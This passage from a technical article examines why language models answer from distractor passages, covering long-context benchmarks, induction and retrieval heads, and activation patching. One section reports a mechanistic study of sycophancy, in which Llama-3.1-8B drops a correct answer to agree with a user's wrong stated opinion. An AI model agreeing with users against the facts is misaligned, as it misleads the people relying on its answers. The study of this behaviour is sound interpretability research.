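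This is good evidence that hard distractors do more harm than their added length explains, but BM25 doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing. It counts shared words, including the names and terms that define the topic, and ignores their order, so a passage can rank highly without containing any matching phrase.

Another experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues suggests that the passages most similar in wording to the question are not always the main problem. GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions that each required two supporting passages, first with all the passages in the prompt and then with only the 16 that BM25 ranked highest. At 512,000 tokens, the full prompt contained about 3,700 passages. For the 79 questions where the top 16 included both supporting passages, accuracy was 70.9 per cent with the 16 passages and 59.5 per cent with all of them. Removing the other passages helped even though they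 shared fewer or less distinctive words with the question. Gao and colleagues also conclude from their filtering experiments that most of the gain comes from shortening the context.

Prompt length had no clear effect on GPT-4.1 below 32,000 tokens, a length at which the prompt already held more than 200 passages. For Gemma-3-4B, the position of the gold passage mattered more than the number of passages. On 40 real questions with 20 passages each, the model scored 52.5 per cent with the gold passage first and 32.5 to 40 per cent with it elsewhere. With the gold passage first, accuracy was about the same with 10 passages as with 30.

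### When the gold passage loses its matching words

The sharper test pairs a paraphrased gold passage with a distractor that keeps the question's wording. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about the effect of paraphrasing. It is a needle-in-a-haystack benchmark in which the question and the needle share almost no words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

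Modarressi and colleagues tested 12 models that did well on prompts of under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of them scored less than half as high as on short prompts. GPT-4o was among the best, but its accuracy still fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent. Since each model could make the connection in a short prompt, missing knowledge cannot explain most of the decline. Oskin's tests with hidden codes showed the same dependence on a shared word at long distances.

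Newer small models also find this difficult. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares NoLiMa with QA-1, a question-answering task from another long-context benchmark:

| Model | Task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
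| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2% | 75.4% |

The two tasks differ in more than word overlap, because NoLiMa also requires outside knowledge. But part of the difficulty seems to be finding the needle. A method that uses the question to change how the model encodes positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7 to 56.5 per cent without teaching it any new facts.

These results suggest that in the Halden example, the model would be more likely to miss a paraphrased gold passage in a long prompt, and so more likely to answer from any distractor. They do not show that it would then choose a distractor that shares the question's wording, because the standard NoLiMa test hides a single needle in irrelevant text. A low score also doesn't show whether the model copied another name or made one up. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the benchmark so that models must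 cite the sentence that supports their answer, which makes it easier to tell whether a model failed to find the needle or found it but failed to use it.

The best-known commercial models in these tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often the leading models of late 2026 confuse passages with the same phrasing. GPT-4.1 made only two errors in 60 same-format prompts, which suggests that tests of stronger models would need many more prompts to measure an effect.

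### Training on irrelevant passages

How easily a passage misleads a model also depends on the model's training. Yandex's technical report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that training a model to answer questions from long documents made it rely on documents too heavily when every training question had its answer in them. Yandex measured this by asking factual questions with and without related documents that did not contain the answer. The documents lowered scores by 30 to 40 per cent. After Yandex added training examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10 per cent.

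The test itself may account for part of the drop. The prompt began with four worked examples whose documents contained the answers, which could encourage a model to look for an answer in the last set of documents too. That set had no gold passage, so the model had to ignore it and answer from memory. Yandex also did not vary the phrasing of the documents.

That skill may not transfer well to prompts that do contain the answer. Amiraz and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts with highly distracting passages and another on ordinary search results. On real search questions without a relevant passage, accuracy rose from 12.8 per cent to 32.0 per cent after training on distracting passages and to 21.0 per cent after training on ordinary results. When the prompt included a relevant passage, accuracy rose from 56.7 per cent to 59.8 per cent after training on distracting passages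 and to 62.4 per cent after training on ordinary results.

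## How to tell which mechanism produced a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers "Peter Lang", and the distractor passage has the words "Institute is" just before that name. Induction heads would produce this answer, but so could a wrong request, retrieval heads that attend to the wrong passage, or a general rise in the logit of "Peter". A wrong answer that repeats a passage's wording therefore does not show that induction heads produced it. Finding induction heads in the model does not show this either, partly because researchers use the term in two ways.

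### Two definitions of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues defined an induction head by its circuit in two-layer models, where it uses the output of a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues, who also studied much larger models, defined it by its behaviour, as any head with high prefix-matching and copying scores on repeated random tokens, regardless of the mechanism that produces those scores.

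Heads that belong to the circuit will get high scores, but other heads may too. In the 28th layer of a large model, a head reads vectors that 27 earlier layers have changed, and many combinations of earlier heads could lead it to the same token. Even in two-layer models, the simple circuit accounts for only part of what these heads do.

Using random tokens is also a problem, because a head that uses grammar or meaning in ordinary text may rely on repetition when neither is available. Olsson and colleagues found high-scoring heads that behave differently on real text. When a passage repeats a sentence in another language, these heads attend to the corresponding words, even if the word order differs.

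High-scoring heads can also have opposite effects on a name. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Four of the heads involved rank in the top tenth on both scores. Two of them copy "Mary" to the output. The other two detect that "John" has appeared twice, and other heads use this information to keep the model from copying "John". So a high score would not show whether a head was promoting "Peter" or helping the model avoid it.

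To show that a large model uses the circuit, a researcher would have to test the connection between the heads. The key at "Peter" should contain a record that "is" came before it. If removing only that record makes the later head stop attending to "Peter", the later head depends on that record, as the circuit requires.

### A matching phrase that induction heads do not explain

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines an error that looks like a clear case of induction. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user, even one who is wrong. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions, once without an opinion and once with a user's incorrect statement, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". Both prompts ended with the beginning of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (". An induction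 head would match these words to the user's and promote "B". They kept only questions the model answered correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it.

They also needed to know when the model retrieves an answer in the ordinary way. For this they used a prompt without an opinion in which they swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The model's letter changes here too, but for a good reason. They then patched activations from the original prompt into each of the other two and measured how far the original answer recovered:

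recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_original − Δ_changed)

Δ is the original answer's logit minus the new answer's. The subscripts refer to the patched run, the unpatched run with the new answer, and the original run. Recovery is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores Δ to its value in the original run.

When the letters were swapped, patching the residual stream at the last position did almost nothing before layer 17. With an opinion in the prompt, recovery began around layer 12, so information from the opinion had reached the last position several layers before the model retrieved an answer. Much of it came through a few early heads, which the researchers call opinion heads. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest heads with their outputs from the original prompt reduced agreement with the user from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

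The researchers then checked whether these were induction heads. They counted a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5 per cent on both prefix matching and copying. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads qualified, and none was among the ten strongest opinion heads.

The lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself, because ten heads chosen at random would include none of the seven about 93 per cent of the time. The near-zero copying scores of all ten opinion heads are stronger evidence. But Chen and colleagues measured copying by how much a head promoted the correct next token in a repeated random sequence. A head that copies whatever it attends to would also score near zero if it did not attend to the repeated continuation.

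Stronger evidence comes from a change of wording in which the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of giving its name or letter. The model still answered with a letter, whereas copying what followed "I believe the answer is" would have produced the first word of the description. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before, and the model followed the wrong opinion more often than when the user gave a letter.

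The opinion heads also seem to pass on mainly a reference to the user's preferred answer, rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues patched these heads' outputs from one trivia question into an unrelated one. This raised the log probability of the first question's wrong answer by only about a fifth as much as patching the later heads that retrieve answers. They conclude that the later heads use the reference to look up the answer in the prompt, which resembles the selection account.

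The later heads were not compared with the seven induction heads, so induction heads may still take part in the lookup. A user's opinion also differs from a retrieved passage, because the user claims to answer the question and the passage about the Holm Institute does not. Training the model to follow instructions raised the average effect of the ten strongest early heads from 0.051 to 0.116 on the recovery scale, which suggests some of their influence is specific to conversation.

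### Reading the question and copying the answer

The sycophancy study found that the error starts before retrieval. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in models that answered from a passage. Its attribution method works backwards through the network from the answer's logit to estimate how much each head and token contributed.

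To find the attention heads that use the prompt, researchers compared two situations. In one, the model answered from a passage that stated something false, such as that the boxer Mike Tyson was a firefighter. In the other, it answered correctly from memory, without the passage. They scored each head by its average credit with the passage minus its average credit without it, and called the 100 highest-scoring heads the in-context heads.

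In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating the top 20 of these heads reduced performance about as much as ablating 100 heads chosen by the original retrieval score. Ablating random heads had little effect. The researchers chose the heads using one set of questions, and ablating them also reduced performance on another set.

Ablating in-context heads also made the model worse at answering from memory, when there was no passage to copy from, so some of these heads must do something other than copy. Kahardipraja and colleagues separated task heads, whose credit goes mainly to the words of the question, from retrieval heads, whose credit goes mainly to the answer in the passage. Credit for the question peaked in the middle layers, and credit for the answer peaked in later ones.

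Credit is only an estimate of a head's influence, so the researchers also intervened. They took the task heads' outputs from a question, such as where someone was educated, and inserted them after another person's biography, with no question in the prompt. In a separate test, they put the title of a famous poem into a biography and increased the retrieval heads' attention to it. The table gives recall, the percentage of the expected words that appeared in the output:

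| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a question from task heads | 94.75 | 88.50 | 88.00 |
| Insert a question from random heads | 18.00 | 9.50 | 7.50 |
| Direct retrieval heads to the title | 93.45 | 97.03 | 87.36 |
| Direct random heads to the title | 15.94 | 8.56 | 3.89 |

The model could wrongly answer "Peter Lang" because task heads carried a request for the director of Holm, or because retrieval heads attended to his name for some other reason. But Variengien and Winsor found that forcing heads to attend elsewhere had much less effect than changing the request. This may be because their prompts still contained the original question, while the poem titles had no question before them that could counteract the copying.

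These experiments never put a gold passage and a distractor passage in the same prompt, so they show what each kind of head can do but not which kind fails when the model has to choose between them.

The researchers also used the retrieval heads' attention to trace an answer to its position in the passage. The position with the highest combined attention was correct 97 per cent of the time in Llama, 96 per cent in Mistral and 84 per cent in Gemma. In a prompt with several passages, the same method might show which mention of "Peter" the model copied, but it would not show why the heads attended to that mention.

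### Repairs that use the right answer

In *The Mechanics of Interference*, Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues (2026) studied actual distractor errors with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It approximates an activation h as b + Dz, where z lists the features' strengths, the columns of D are their directions, and b is a constant. Researchers can change z and see how the model's answer changes.

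The study tested Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models on three question-answering benchmarks, using only questions on which distractors misled the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), reports about 255 such cases per model, each with the gold passage between two hard distractors. The method finds the first token where the wrong answer differs from the right one, then adjusts the features until the model favours the right token. The weights of the model and the autoencoder do not change.

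The edits corrected up to 94 per cent of the selected cases. Giannetti and colleagues conclude that interference from distractors is localised, because changing a few features was enough to correct it. But the method is given the right answer and searches for a change that produces it, so the edit it finds may not act where the error began. In the Halden example, the edit could raise the logit of "Maria" directly without changing whatever had promoted "Peter".

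Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise interpret the result as evidence that errors can be repaired when the answer is known, not that the method can detect or correct them by itself. The study selected cases that had already failed, so its recovery rate cannot be compared with accuracy on ordinary questions.

Their survey includes a small numerical example of how even an exact repair can mislead. Imagine an activation with three numbers, where the output is the sum of the last two:

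| Run | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, patched from A along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The two unpatched runs give different outputs because their third numbers differ. Their first numbers also differ, but this has no effect. The second number could affect the output, but it is 0 in both runs. The patch copies only the part of the difference between A and B that lies along (1, 1, 0). This reproduces A's output by changing the second number while the third stays at 0, which is a route to the answer that the model did not use in either unpatched run.

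In the Halden example, the first number might indicate whether a passage repeats the question's wording. A researcher who patched along this direction could conclude that wording caused the error, even though the wording had no effect in the unpatched model. Patching the entire residual stream avoids this mistake because it also replaces the third number, but it cannot show which part of the vector mattered.

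To make such edits more informative, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing them with edits of the same size in other directions, using replacement values that occur naturally in the model, and measuring effects on unrelated outputs. Sparse autoencoders also need a check for their own errors, since b + Dz only approximates the original activation h. Adding D(z′ − z) to h, where z′ contains the edited features, keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, while replacing h with b + Dz′ would change that part too.

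### Four versions of the Halden prompt

A researcher can change the passages one feature at a time to narrow down the causes before examining the model's internals. The versions below all end with "The director of the Halden Institute is". Both passages about an institute name it before its director, so word order favours neither.

| Version | Gold passage | Distractor passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor matches | Since 2019 the Halden Institute has had a new leader, Maria Voss. | The director of the Holm Institute is Peter Lang. |
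| Both match | The director of the Halden Institute is Maria Voss. | The director of the Holm Institute is Peter Lang. |
| Name only | Since 2019 the Halden Institute has had a new leader, Maria Voss. | Reporters spoke to Peter Lang on Tuesday. |
| Reworded | Since 2019 the Halden Institute has had a new leader, Maria Voss. | In charge of Holm these days: Peter Lang. |

A real test would use many invented names and institutes, swap the names between the passages, and vary which passage comes first. Otherwise the model might answer "Peter" because that name is more common or because the passage containing it is closer to the question.

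The next table gives the expected change in wrong answers compared with the version where only the distractor matches. These predictions are inferred from the four accounts for this example and are not experimental results. The selection account has two rows because a wrong request could be for different things.

| Account | Both match | Name only | Reworded | Same predictions as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
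| Induction: heads match exact words | Fewer | Far fewer | Far fewer | Selection, phrase |
| Selection, phrase: the request is for whatever followed "Institute is" | Fewer | Far fewer | Far fewer | Induction |
| Selection, institute: the request is for the director of Holm | No change | Far fewer | No change | Retrieval heads |
| Retrieval heads: they attend to any passage about an institute's director | No change | Far fewer | No change | Selection, institute |
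| Entrainment: presence alone raises the logit | No change | No change | No change | None |

If induction heads cause the errors, there should be fewer in the version where both passages match, because heads that compare two tokens would match both passages equally and heads that also match "Halden" would favour "Maria". If the model instead requests whatever followed "Institute is", that request would also become ambiguous, so counting wrong answers cannot separate the two explanations.

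The row for retrieval heads depends on an added assumption, because the account does not specify what draws the heads to a passage. If exact wording draws them, they should behave like induction heads in all four versions. Under the selection account, a correct request can also lead to the wrong record. If the records' meaning causes that mix-up, the predictions are the same as for a request about Holm.

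Induction heads that match by meaning should match "leader" in the gold passage with "director" in the question, which would help the model answer "Maria Voss". They can therefore explain an error that persists after rewording only if something makes the Holm passage a better match than the Halden one.

Entrainment raises the scores of both names, so it can decide the answer only when other parts of the model leave them nearly tied. In the simplest version of this account, the wording should make no difference to this effect. But meaning also affects how much the scores rise, so somewhat fewer errors in the name-only version would still be consistent with the account. If errors almost disappeared in that version, a name's presence alone could not be the main cause.

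These comparisons need many prompts. Suppose the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time when only the distractor matches the question's wording and 10 per cent when the distractor is reworded. A researcher would need about 200 prompts of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The gap between the two names' logits can reveal smaller effects, because it may change even when the answer does not.

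### Two tests inside the model

Patching in a clean request can distinguish some of the explanations that the four versions can't. The clean prompt contains one passage, "Since 2019 the Halden Institute has had a new leader, Clara Moss", and the same final sentence. At a layer where request-patching works, the researcher copies the residual stream from the clean prompt's final "is" into a prompt that the model answered wrongly. If the model then answers "Clara Moss", the layer was too late, because the copied vector already contained an answer.

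If a wrong request caused the error, the patched model should answer "Maria Voss". An induction head in a later layer should still promote "Peter", because the clean vector also comes from a sentence that ends with "Institute is". But the patch would also erase anything an earlier induction head had copied, as in Variengien and Winsor's repairs.

Patching in the opposite direction can resolve this. The researcher copies the vector from the failed run into a prompt that names Ivan Reed as the director of Holm and never mentions Peter Lang. If the model answers "Peter Lang", the vector already contained his name. If it answers "Ivan Reed", the vector encoded what to look up, and later layers retrieved it from the new prompt.

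The other test measures attention to the token after the matching phrase. In the original distractor passage, that token is "Peter". Retrieval heads would also attend to it when the model makes this error, so we can learn little from attention there. Adding "currently" separates the matching phrase from the name, as in "The director of the Holm Institute is currently Peter Lang."

A token induction head at the final "is" should now attend to "currently", while a head that retrieves the director of Holm should still attend to "Peter". Runs where the model produces "Peter" immediately are the most informative, because attention to "currently" cannot have supplied that name. If the model writes "currently" first, the words "is currently" match the distractor passage, and an induction head could then supply "Peter" one step later, so counting full answers would not distinguish the two cases.

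The predictions for both tests, again inferred from the accounts, are:

| Account | Answer with a clean request | Attention at the final "is" when "currently" follows the match |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | "Peter Lang" if the heads act after the patched layer, otherwise possibly "Maria Voss" | "currently" |
| Selection, phrase | "Maria Voss" | "currently" |
| Selection, institute | "Maria Voss" | "Peter" |
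| Retrieval heads, drawn by topic | "Peter Lang" | "Peter" |
| Entrainment | "Peter Lang" if the heads act after the patched layer, otherwise possibly "Maria Voss" | "Peter", in the name-only version too |

Retrieval heads and entrainment can still give the same results in these tests, but the name-only version distinguishes them. A wrong link between "Halden" and a passage could also persist despite the clean request, because later layers can read the vector at "Halden" again. The researcher would then need to patch every position from "Halden" to "is".

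A head can attend to "currently" or "Peter" without affecting the answer. To test whether it does affect the answer, the researcher can block only that attention, in the heads that showed it, using the method of He and colleagues, and see whether the answer changes. For comparison, the researcher can also block the same heads' attention to another word.

All these tests look for something that promotes "Peter", but the model may instead have suppressed "Maria". In Chen and colleagues' experiments, when the user asked only "Are you sure?", without naming another answer, a largely different set of heads was involved. Several of them encoded the model's original, correct answer, and the researchers conclude that these heads suppressed it. A rise in one logit can change the difference between the two as much as a fall in the other, so a researcher should also record each name's logit separately,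 relative to the average over the vocabulary.
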